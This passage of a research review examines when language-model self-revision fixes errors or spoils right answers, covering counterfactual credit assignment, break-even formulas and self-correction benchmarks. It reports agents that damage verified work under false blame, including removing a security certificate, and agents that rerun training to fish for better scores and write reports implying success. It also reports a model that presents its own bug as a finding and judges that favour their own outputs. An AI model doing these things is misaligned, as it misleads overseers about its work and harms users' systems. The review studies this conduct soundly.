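*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) sets the baseline by calculating what other actions would have earned under the same random events. In the server example, the hour with one extra unit of servers cost 9. Hours with the same traffic and the usual servers cost 6 on average, so the extra unit seems to have added 3. But that particular hour would have cost 7 without the extra unit, so the unit added 2 and the price surge added the other 1. Surges average out over many hours, so both baselines eventually give the right result, but the counterfactual one can do so with less data.

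The REINFORCE Look Back method is unbiased if its counterfactuals are exact for some causal model that gives the right probabilities for the environment, even if that model isn't the true one. The method can therefore be wrong about what would have happened in each run and still be right on average. A developer who wants to know why one run failed can't rely on this averaging.

The counterfactual baseline also doesn't always reduce noise. With groups of four runs, it is proven to beat independent reruns if luck that affects all actions equally varies at least 3.8 times as much as luck that changes how they compare. The price surge is the first, helpful kind, because it adds the same amount to the bill however many servers are running.

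Kim and colleagues tested the method on simple decision problems and on the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, where the player avoids randomly placed obstacles. When training used learned models of the game, agents trained with counterfactual baselines hit 3.8% of obstacles, while those trained with independent imagined runs hit 7.9%. The second group's results varied widely across 15 training runs, so a few very bad runs may account for much of the gap. None of these agents was a language model. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) applies the same idea to language-model search agents whose tools are deterministic or have stored results.

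Some methods with "counterfactual" in their name don't run the alternative. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes one in which a language model estimates how the run might have gone, so the credit depends on that model's guess.

*CASI* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides credit among search queries in an advertising system. A language model writes five queries at once, the system merges their results, and only the whole set gets a reward. CASI runs each query once, stores the results and scores all 31 possible combinations with a fixed evaluator. These are set interventions because they change only which queries are in the set. CASI then uses Shapley values to turn the scores into credit for each query.

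A simpler rule, Singleton, scores each query alone. In the refund example, it would give each repair zero credit. Scoring each repair by removing it from the complete set would instead give each one full credit. Cheng and colleagues prove that with four or more actions, the two kinds of measurement together don't generally determine the Shapley values. If the actions don't interact, all three methods agree and the extra evaluations are unnecessary.

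To check the credits, Cheng and colleagues replayed the advertising auctions for 1,200 requests and calculated Shapley values from the results. CASI's credits had a median similarity to these values of 0.424, compared with 0.388 for Singleton, where 1 is a perfect match. With a second evaluator that ranked the results again for every combination, CASI did no better than Singleton (0.601 against 0.603). The reference values also favour CASI somewhat, because they use the same Shapley formula as CASI.

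The trained systems differed much more. The average auction value was 66.7 with CASI, 55.0 with Singleton and 43.3 when every query received the same reward. The model had scored 60.3 before this training, so both simpler methods made it worse. It is unclear how such a small improvement in credit could make such a large difference. In a live test on 10% of traffic, the CASI-trained model raised value for advertisers by 3.5% over the existing system, but the test did not include a model trained with Singleton.

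## When does revision fix errors, and when does it spoil right answers?

CausalFlow and similar methods repair runs already known to have failed. An agent reviewing its own work usually doesn't know whether its answer is right, so it revises good answers along with bad ones. Whether revision helps depends on how many wrong answers it fixes and how many right ones it spoils.

### Early gains and the answer key

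Two 2023 methods, Self-Refine and Reflexion, made self-critique popular. In Reflexion, an agent writes reflections on its attempts and keeps them in memory for the next try. Both papers reported gains over a single attempt. Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that gains on reasoning problems had depended on using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Without those answers, the gains vanished and accuracy sometimes fell.

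An answer key helps so much because the model then revises only its wrong answers. Suppose a model guesses at random among five options and picks a different one whenever the key shows that its first guess was wrong. After one retry, its accuracy rises from 20% to 40%, though it is still only guessing. On yes-or-no questions, it would reach 100%.

A 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues found that self-correction works mainly with reliable external feedback and that many positive reports rest on unfair evaluations, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code. A model's own feedback can also mislead it. The review cites a 16.3% false-positive rate for the tests that Reflexion wrote for short Python programs, where a false positive is a wrong program that passes.

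### The break-even point

The recovery rate, R, is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right. The harm rate, H, is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. If A is the accuracy before revision, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

Take a recovery rate of 30%, a harm rate of 5% and 1,000 questions. A model that starts at 50% accuracy fixes 150 of its 500 wrong answers and spoils 25 of its 500 right ones, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. A model that starts at 90% fixes 30 of 100 and spoils 45 of 900, a loss of 1.5 points. Both models are equally good at revising, but the second has far more right answers to lose. Revision breaks even when

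A = R / (R + H)

which is about 86% here.

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, derive the same threshold for each round of a loop. If every round fixed 30% of wrong answers and spoiled 5% of right ones, repeated revision would move every model's accuracy towards 86%, so a model that started at 95% would get worse.

In practice, the rates of fixing and breaking answers change from round to round. Gao and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, revise faulty Python functions three times, showing it current test results each time. After the first revision 82.0% of the programs were correct, but after the second only 67.3% were. The share that had been correct at some point rose from 82.0% to 84.7%. Across the 150 runs, these figures mean the second revision fixed 4 programs and broke 26. Some of the breakage may be due to format. In a related experiment, the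 same model spoiled five correct programs when it had current test results, each time because it replied that it was done and included no code.

### Revision in 82 settings

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured intrinsic self-correction in 29 open-weight models, using questions from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from correlations). Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

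The table shows six of the settings, with break-even points calculated from Zhang's counts.

| Model and benchmark | Initial accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
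| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | 92% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | 89% | +7.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B made the largest gain in the table even though revision spoiled almost a fifth of its right answers, because it started with only 230 right answers and 1,089 wrong ones. Llama-3.1-70B had the same recovery rate on BoolQ and a much lower harm rate, but it lost accuracy because 89% of its initial answers were right.

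Some of these changes probably have little to do with reasoning. Models like these normally solve most GSM8K problems, so a first score of 17.4% suggests that many answers were cut off or in the wrong format. Revision may then have repaired the format. On Corr2Cause, always answering "no" scores about 85%. Three models scored exactly 84.77% before revision, and two of them scored exactly the same afterwards, as they would if they had answered "no" every time. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B rose 27.6 points on Corr2Cause, from 56.1% to 83.7%. This may mostly be because the revision prompt, which warns against unjustified conclusions, led it to answer "no" more often.

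Unreadable answers can also make revision look worse than it is. Devstral-2-123B's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 91.4% to 30.5%, which is hard to explain by poor judgement because guessing would give about 50%. Generation settings and answer formats varied between models, and the study includes no commercial frontier models.

### How wording changes the result

Zhang tested five revision prompts on 11 models, using BoolQ and keeping the first answers fixed. Two prompts encouraged the model to keep its answer, two encouraged it to switch, and one was meant to be neutral. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral prompt lowered it least. The more strongly a prompt pushed for a switch, the more right answers the models lost, and the extra corrections did not make up for these losses. Even the neutral prompt told the model not to change its answer unless the passage clearly contradicted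 it.

A prompt that demands changes can spoil correct answers. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) describes a model that solved 95.1% of the short programming problems in HumanEval. A second call to the same model fixed 4 programs and broke 51, lowering the score to 66.5%. The system was supposed to revise only uncertain answers, which it detected by phrases such as "might be". Python comments often contain such phrases, so the system sent all 164 programs for revision, with a prompt that forced a rewrite. A later version let the model reply that a program was correct, in which case the system kept the original.

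Asking for more than a verdict can also make a reviewer reject more correct work. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models review short programs that they had not written. The models rejected 10.6% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when also asked to explain and fix any fault. After Farrag corrected mistakes in the benchmark's labels, the figures were 3.7% and 5.9%.

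Pushing a model to reconsider may lead it both to fix more wrong answers and to spoil more right ones, because both partly reflect a general readiness to change. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that in three small models limited to short replies, the internal signals that predicted when a model would correct a wrong answer also weakly predicted when it would abandon a right one. Reply length affected whether the models corrected themselves or simply gave in, so a model asked to reconsider should have room to reason before it answers.

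### Choosing when to revise

A developer can keep every first answer, accept every revision, or use a gate that decides case by case. Zhang's gate is a small classifier that uses the first answer's confidence, length and format to decide before any revision. Deciding when to revise is harder than spotting wrong answers, because a wrong answer may well stay wrong after revision.

For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the gate scored only 0.6 points higher than revising everything. For Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on Corr2Cause, the gate missed the entire 27.6-point gain. Zhang also chose one of the three policies for each setting, and in 10 of the 82 settings the chosen policy did worse than never revising.

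Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every gate was tested on examples it had not been trained on. A gate also needs labelled examples from the task. A developer can first use these to measure the recovery and harm rates, which may be enough to decide whether to revise.

Accuracy gives spoiled and fixed answers equal weight, but users may weigh them differently. If spoiling an answer is c times as bad as fixing one is good, the break-even point becomes R / (R + c × H). With the earlier rates of 30% and 5%, and c = 3, it drops from 86% to 67%. An agent that can delete data or send payments should therefore revise finished work less readily than one that answers quiz questions.

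### Do stronger models make harder errors?

In a study of school mathematics problems, Li claims that weaker models correct a larger share of their errors, a pattern called the accuracy-correction paradox. DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% of the problems and corrected 17% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 solved 66% and corrected 27%, and Claude 3 Haiku solved 70% and corrected 29%. Li suggests that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weak ones make more arithmetic slips.

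DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and corrected 5 of them. It would have corrected 8 at GPT-3.5's rate, so the gap between the two models could easily be chance. The models also classified their own errors, and the published percentages fit samples of just eight or nine errors per model. When models could check and solve again for up to three rounds, GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors, Claude 3 Haiku 61% and DeepSeek-Chat 20%. This much wider gap is too large to be chance, though a few of DeepSeek-Chat's 30 recorded errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which no revision could fix.

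In Zhang's GSM8K results, the recovery rate did not fall steadily as starting accuracy rose. It was 35% for a model that started at 17% accuracy, 48% for one that started at 80%, and 27% for one that started at 92%.

A simpler reason why revision helps strong models less is that they have fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to lose. This base-rate effect explains a smaller net gain, but not a lower recovery rate. Li didn't measure harm rates, so that study can't show how much each explanation contributes.

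*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing counts for two recent models on 116 programming problems. The reviewer could read and rewrite the draft but could not run it.

| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% to 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% to 89.7% |
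| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% to 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% to 82.8% |

Both reviewers fixed most of GPT-5.5's failures but only 3 of Claude Opus 4.7's 10. The stronger writer's errors seem harder to correct. But the problems a strong writer gets wrong are probably the hardest in the set, so its errors need not be deeper in Li's sense.

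However, the base rate matters more. If GPT-5.5 kept its recovery and harm rates but started from Claude Opus 4.7's 91.4%, reviewing itself would lower its score by about 1 point instead of raising it by 13. If Claude Opus 4.7 kept its harm rate but fixed its failures as often as GPT-5.5 does, it would gain about 3 points instead of none. With only ten failures, these estimates are rough, but harder errors seem to explain a small part of the difference between the two models.

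### Newer models

Revision can still help a strong model when answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models logical formulas and asked for values that make each formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, the gains were larger for task types that other models had rated easy to check.

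Revision raised accuracy only slightly on questions whose answers are hard to check. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Gemini 3 Pro fixed 25% of its wrong answers and spoiled 3.5% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1%. On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 spoiled 77% of its right answers, but its accuracy still rose by 2.5 points because only 11% of its first answers had been right. Many of those right answers must have been lucky guesses, so the 77% loss is less worrying than it seems. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with asking the same question again, so some of the gains may come from the second attempt alone.

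Reasoning models also reconsider before they give an answer. *AhaPro* (2026) tracks this on rebus puzzles by comparing the first answer a model favours in its reasoning with its final one. Excluding one case where the two answers were nearly identical, Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected 3 of 99 wrong first answers. Its total number of right answers did not change, so it must also have spoiled 3 of its 73 right first answers.

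No one seems to have published how often Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 fix wrong answers or spoil right ones when revising their own work. The closest evidence comes from Farrag, who had GPT-6.2 Astra review other people's programs as a coding agent. It rejected all 157 faulty programs, but also 26 of the 143 labelled correct (18.2%). The agent ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it tested only its own replacement program, without checking whether the original failed.

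Rejecting a correct program does no damage if the replacement also works. The six other reviewer models rejected 16.0% of the programs labelled correct, and 17.5% of their edits to those programs failed the tests or did not run. Applying every edit automatically would therefore have broken about 3% of the programs labelled correct. When these models caught a fault, their edits repaired the program in 93.1% of reviews. However, the programs were short functions with known bugs, which are probably easier to find than a model's own mistakes.

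Farrag also found real defects in 79 programs that had passed an audit of the labels. Label errors like these matter more as models improve. A model that is right 95% of the time and fixes half of its errors gains from revision only if it spoils fewer than 2.6% of its right answers. A few wrong labels could easily hide a harm rate that small or falsely suggest one.

### When an agent undoes finished work

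On a multi-step task, revision can damage things that already work. If each unnecessary review of a finished file has a 3% chance of breaking it, ten reviews have a 26% chance of breaking it at least once.

A review can do damage even when its diagnosis is right. *SpecForge* (2026) describes ACE, an agent method that writes descriptions of a program's parts and rewrites all of them whenever it updates its list of rules. At one point ACE correctly concluded that its descriptions left out important details, but the rewrite also changed descriptions that had been fully correct. Its overall score fell from 0.670 to 0.604, and it spent much of its remaining effort getting back to where it had been. Checking can also do damage before anything is revised. In *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026), a reviewer's keyboard and reboot tests disturbed a working desktop,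 which the agent then had to restore.

Long trajectories also contain old error messages, which can lead a model to break correct code. Gao and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model correct programs along with failure reports from earlier, faulty versions. The model spoiled 34 of 135 programs, compared with 4 when the test results were current. A smaller model, given a program that correctly shifted letters by 4 places, changed the shift back to 12 after reading an old report.

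The largest measurements of damage come from tests in which someone else blames the agent. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) let agents reach a verified correct state, then falsely blamed their work for a later problem. The agents had evidence that their work was right but could not settle the accusation, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work in 12.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol removed a website's security certificate even though it had recognised that no replacement existed.

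The agents were 7 points less likely to defend work they had completed and verified in the same session than work they had inherited with saved evidence. Every accusation in the benchmark is false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would never damage anything. The results therefore show how often agents damage correct work under pressure, but not how often they fix real errors. An agent that reviews its work unprompted may behave quite differently.

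*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) comes closer to ordinary self-revision. In it, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents worked on 55 real software issues for four rounds, with different amounts of information about the previous attempt. The gain from each extra round shrank towards zero. The agents may have been running out of useful changes, but the unsolved issues were also fewer and harder by then. A net gain could also shrink either because an agent has stopped changing its work or because it is breaking about as much as it fixes. For long tasks such as research or system administration, there seem to be no published figures on how often current agents fix errors or introduce new ones when they revise without being told that something is wrong.

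## Why do models miss their own mistakes?

A model may fail to correct an error when it rereads its work because it cannot recognise the error, or it may fail to correct one that it would have corrected in someone else's work. Only the first problem calls for a more capable model. To explain the second, researchers have suggested that models treat their own text differently from other people's, that they prefer it, and that much of their visible checking only repeats the first answer.

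### Finding an error and fixing it

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Tyen and colleagues as one explanation for failed self-correction. Tyen and colleagues found that models were poor at locating the wrong step in a chain of reasoning but could often correct it once told where it was. Giving the location also reveals that there is an error, which is information an agent reviewing its own work doesn't have.

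Correcting an error can be harder than finding it. In Li's tests, GPT-3.5 recognised most of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected far fewer. GPT-6.2 Astra caught every faulty program in Farrag's study, but it had not written them. A test of whether authorship matters has to keep the error the same and change only whose it is.

### The same error in the model's reply or the user's message

Tsui's benchmark inserts the same error into either the model's reply or the user's message. Suppose the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is 3. In one version, Tsui puts the 3 at the start of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the 3, and the model writes a new reply. In Tsui's example, the model ends its reply without comment in the first version and corrects the user in the second.

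The measure compares how often the model reaches the right final answer in the two versions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without reasoning. A model has a blind spot of about that size (1 − 28/80 = 65%) if it gets 80% right when the error is the user's but 28% right when the error is its own. The errors ranged from off-by-one answers on trivial questions to genuine mistakes in solutions to harder mathematics problems. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

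Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table shows how often some of the models, and related models that reason before answering, recovered from an error in their own reply.

| Model without reasoning | No cue | With "Wait" | Related reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
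| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

Qwen3-32B could evidently solve most of these problems but rarely did so until prompted to continue. However, every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so these figures don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

Tsui blames training data for models' blind spot to their own mistakes. In five common datasets for fine-tuning ordinary chat models, the typical example contains no correction markers such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such examples, almost none of them about mathematics, reduced its blind spot on the benchmark by 76%.

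This also helps explain why reasoning models have a small blind spot or even a negative one, meaning they correct their own errors more often than the user's. On school mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B recovered from 91.6% of errors in its own reply and 88.9% of errors in the user's message. But the 8-billion-parameter version still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions.

### How much of this is about authorship?

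The two versions of each question differ in where the wrong answer appears as well as in whose answer it is. When it comes at the end of the model's own reply, the reply looks finished and the model can stop. When it is in the user's message, the model has to write something. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of these two differences. Part of the blind spot is therefore probably a failure to keep writing, which would explain why one word helps so much.

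Tsui also studied the internal activations of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The average difference between a model's activations in the two versions gives a direction, and shifting the activations along it towards the "user's message" side made both models correct more of their own errors. When the shift was large, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before making the correction, as if its earlier text were someone else's message. Adding "Wait" hardly shifted either model's activations along this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way.

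The most relevant result for an agent concerns errors that models made themselves. Tsui collected mistakes that models had left uncorrected and showed them to the models as part of a user's message, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors that a model could have caught, because a model might miss the rest for reasons other than lack of knowledge. But on this evidence, making a model's own error look like a user's seldom gets the model to catch it. The 64.5% figure applies to inserted errors, many of which the model would never have made.

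The blind spot is also a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a model corrects errors overall. A model that recovers from 8% of the user's errors and 4% of its own has the same blind spot as one that recovers from 80% and 40%. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B had a fairly small blind spot of 21% on the harder mathematics problems, but it reached the right answer in only 29.5% of cases even when the error was the user's.

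### Reviewing in a fresh session

If a model misses errors because it sees its work as its own, it should find more of them in a new session that contains only the finished work. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote 30 short functions, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song's procedure planted five errors in each. The model then reviewed the pieces under four conditions, up to three times each.

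| Review | Planted errors found | Reported errors that were planted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| One review in the original session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the original session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. In the first run, its advantage over a single review in the original session was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d of 0.52 (d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences). Its advantage over a second review in the original session was larger, with a d of 0.72.

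Song later corrected this. The fresh session came first only in the first run, and across all runs only its advantage over the second review is statistically clear (p = 0.004). Its 1.5-point lead over a single ordinary review could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Song also discarded one run of ordinary reviews because 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files, so nobody could confirm that the model had produced them. With that run included, all three comparisons would have been statistically significant.

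The comparison between a fresh session and a single ordinary review bears most directly on authorship, and it shows no reliable difference. The second-review result concerns repetition. It suggests that looking again in the same session is a poor use of effort, since the second review found no more planted errors than a single review and more of what it reported was wrong.

Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a fresh session, because the model reviewed in Korean in the original session and in English in the fresh one, and the scoring program compared its findings with Korean descriptions. Some findings scored as false may have been real errors the model made while writing, which weren't on Song's list. Planted errors are also a poor test of a fresh session's main limitation, which is that the model has the same false beliefs in every session.

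The code reviews by Xiang and colleagues suggest the same thing. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 fixed the same number of Claude's failed programs. Claude fixed somewhat more of GPT-5.5's failed programs than GPT-5.5 did, but Claude may just be the better reviewer.

### Preference for one's own work

A model could also spot a flaw in its work but judge it too leniently. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models score summaries from 1 to 5, including their own. They normalised the scores in pairs, so if GPT-4 gave its own summary 3.0 and Claude 2's summary of the same article 2.0, Claude 2's normalised score was 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4, where 0.5 would mean no preference. GPT-4 was much better at recognising its own summaries than two weaker models were at recognising theirs.

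A score of 0.4 doesn't prove bias, because GPT-4's summary may have been better. Researchers can avoid this problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text has exactly three paragraphs. Even then, judges tend to favour their own outputs, and can be over 50% more likely to pass an output that fails a criterion when it is their own. At that rate, a judge that wrongly passes 20% of other models' failures would pass more than 30% of its own.

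This bias doesn't appear everywhere. Wang and colleagues found no sign that GPT-5.4 favoured GPT-5.5's alternative histories. Under pressure, models may even show the opposite bias. When Mao and colleagues falsely accused agents, the agents were less likely to defend work they had just completed than work they had inherited.

Models have also preferred their own work in realistic research tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own work and grades the results by the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard on any task in the November 2026 round. On the research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

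The model's preference for its own chart could come from its taste rather than from having made the chart. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer drew a simple one. A model that likes crowded charts will draw one and then prefer it, and it would probably also prefer a crowded chart by someone else. To test this, one could ask the model to choose between the human's chart and a crowded chart like its own from another model, without saying who made either. If it still chose the crowded one, hiding the author would not fix the problem.

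In the same round, GPT-6 Astra failed to check for a mistake of its own. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the limit on how much they could write, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Repeating a few of the failed runs with a higher limit would have shown that its own setting had caused the failures.

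### What happens after the first answer

Reasoning models often keep checking after they have an answer, sometimes at great length. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what this checking achieves. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Another model marked every place where a solution reached a possible answer, and people who checked a sample agreed with 94% of the marks. Kang and colleagues call the text between one possible answer and the next a reflection, and sort reflections by whether the answer changed.

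Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

These figures make reflection look less useful than it is. The 2% is a share of all reflections, including those where the first answer was already right and there was nothing to correct. A solution that goes from a wrong answer to the right one and then repeats it four times counts as one correction in five reflections, even though that correction decided the outcome. If 80% of a model's first answers are right, a gain of 3 points removes 15% of its errors. Kang and colleagues also count only what comes after the first complete answer, so their figures leave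 out mistakes the model corrects before then.

Their experiment suggests that training on reflection teaches models more about solving problems than about catching mistakes. They took correct solutions in which the answer appeared more than six times, and made six training sets by cutting the solutions off after the first appearance, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned two models on each set, with the same number of tokens in every set. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the longest solutions than after training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for 0.3.

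Kang and colleagues propose stopping a model once it has produced a few plausible answers. This saved 24.5% of the tokens but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%, about as much as reflection had raised it. That loss may be acceptable for a homework helper but not for an agent with access to a company's database.

All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, but *AhaPro* found in 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Flash also corrected very few of its wrong first answers.

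### Corrections that the reasoning doesn't show

A model may do some checking that its visible reasoning doesn't show. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6 into a model's reasoning and let it continue. In three DeepSeek-R1 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, the error usually carried through the rest of the reasoning to a wrong result. Yet the final answer given after the reasoning was correct in 55% to 78% of school mathematics problems. The models openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of the problems. Qwen3-4B did so more often, in 43% of these problems and 82% of a harder set.

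The models might have silently corrected the errors because they had memorised the answers, or because they ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again. Phan and colleagues tested for memorisation with new, unpublished problems. To test whether the models were solving the problem again, they hid the question or made the final answer begin with a reference to the earlier reasoning. The silent corrections persisted in every case.

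They then compared a model's activations while it wrote the final answer in two kinds of run, those with an inserted error that it silently corrected and normal ones. The average difference, taken over about 1,000 questions, is what they call the critique vector:

v = average of (activations after an inserted error − activations in the normal run)

For one model, the list of words this vector makes more likely began with "Wait" and included several words for "but" and "however". For another, it included "wrongly" and "Nope". Adding the vector to a model's activations made the model better at spotting mistakes, and subtracting it made the model worse. This is better evidence than the word lists alone, because it shows that the vector affects behaviour.

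The same models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. Phan and colleagues report a recovery rate of 1.9% for the smallest R1 model on school mathematics and below 1% in every other case, but those are shares of all the problems, including the many where the reasoning was right. Among school mathematics problems where the reasoning went wrong, the four models gave a right final answer in about 5% to 11%, which is still far below the rate for inserted errors.

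Phan and colleagues interpret the gap as a critique ability that models have but don't use on their normal reasoning. A simpler explanation may be that inserted errors are easier to correct. A model that can add 3 and 4 can easily correct an inserted answer of 6, but its own errors are the ones that its knowledge and checking failed to prevent. If it misread the question, it will probably misread it again when it writes the final answer. Tsui used a quite different method and also found figures for natural errors in single digits or just above, so tests with inserted errors probably overstate how much ability goes unused.

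### Does confidence rise without accuracy?

Critics sometimes say that self-critique makes a model more confident in its answers without making it more accurate. Researchers could test this by asking a model, before and after a critique, how likely its answer is to be correct, and reporting the results separately for right and wrong answers. If confidence rose on the right answers and fell on the wrong ones, the critique would be informative even if no answer changed. If confidence rose equally on both, the critics would be right. None of the experiments above measured this, so they leave the claim about confidence open.

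The rates at which a review approves right and wrong answers help to show how much confidence it could justify. Suppose 800 of an agent's 1,000 answers are right, and its review approves 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. It approves 760 right answers and 180 wrong ones, so an approved answer has an 81% chance of being right, compared with 80% before the review. If a set of tests approved the same share of right answers but only 20% of the wrong ones, that chance would be 95%. A review that nearly always confirms the first answer, as Kang and colleagues found with reflection, should leave a model about as confident as it was before.

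There is better evidence that agents overstate what they have achieved. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new training technique. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol's technique brought 15% of the gain from one that human researchers had recently published. Both agents wrote reports that implied success.

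Both of these agents reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. A confident report therefore doesn't always mean that the model failed to notice the mistake, so a study of confidence would have to compare what a model states in its report with what it wrote while working.

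## What makes a critique loop reliable?

A model that overstates its own success is a poor judge of when to stop revising. To get around this, developers have given the model outside feedback, had a separate agent review its work, trained the model to correct itself, or dropped the critique and used the computing power for more attempts.

### Feedback from outside the model

In 2023, Zhibin Gou and colleagues introduced CRITIC, which lets a model check its answer with tools before revising it. For example, the model could look up a factual claim with a search engine or run a mathematical solution as a Python program. With CRITIC, ChatGPT gained 7.7 points of F1 across three question-answering tests and 7.0 points of accuracy across three mathematics tests. Without the tools, the gains shrank or turned into losses.

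Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues found a similar difference in planning the same year. GPT-4 had to list the moves that would rearrange stacks of blocks, and a program can check such a list move by move. GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 problems in a single attempt, 55 when a second copy of GPT-4 criticised its plans, and 88 when the program did. The GPT-4 critic had approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were wrong.

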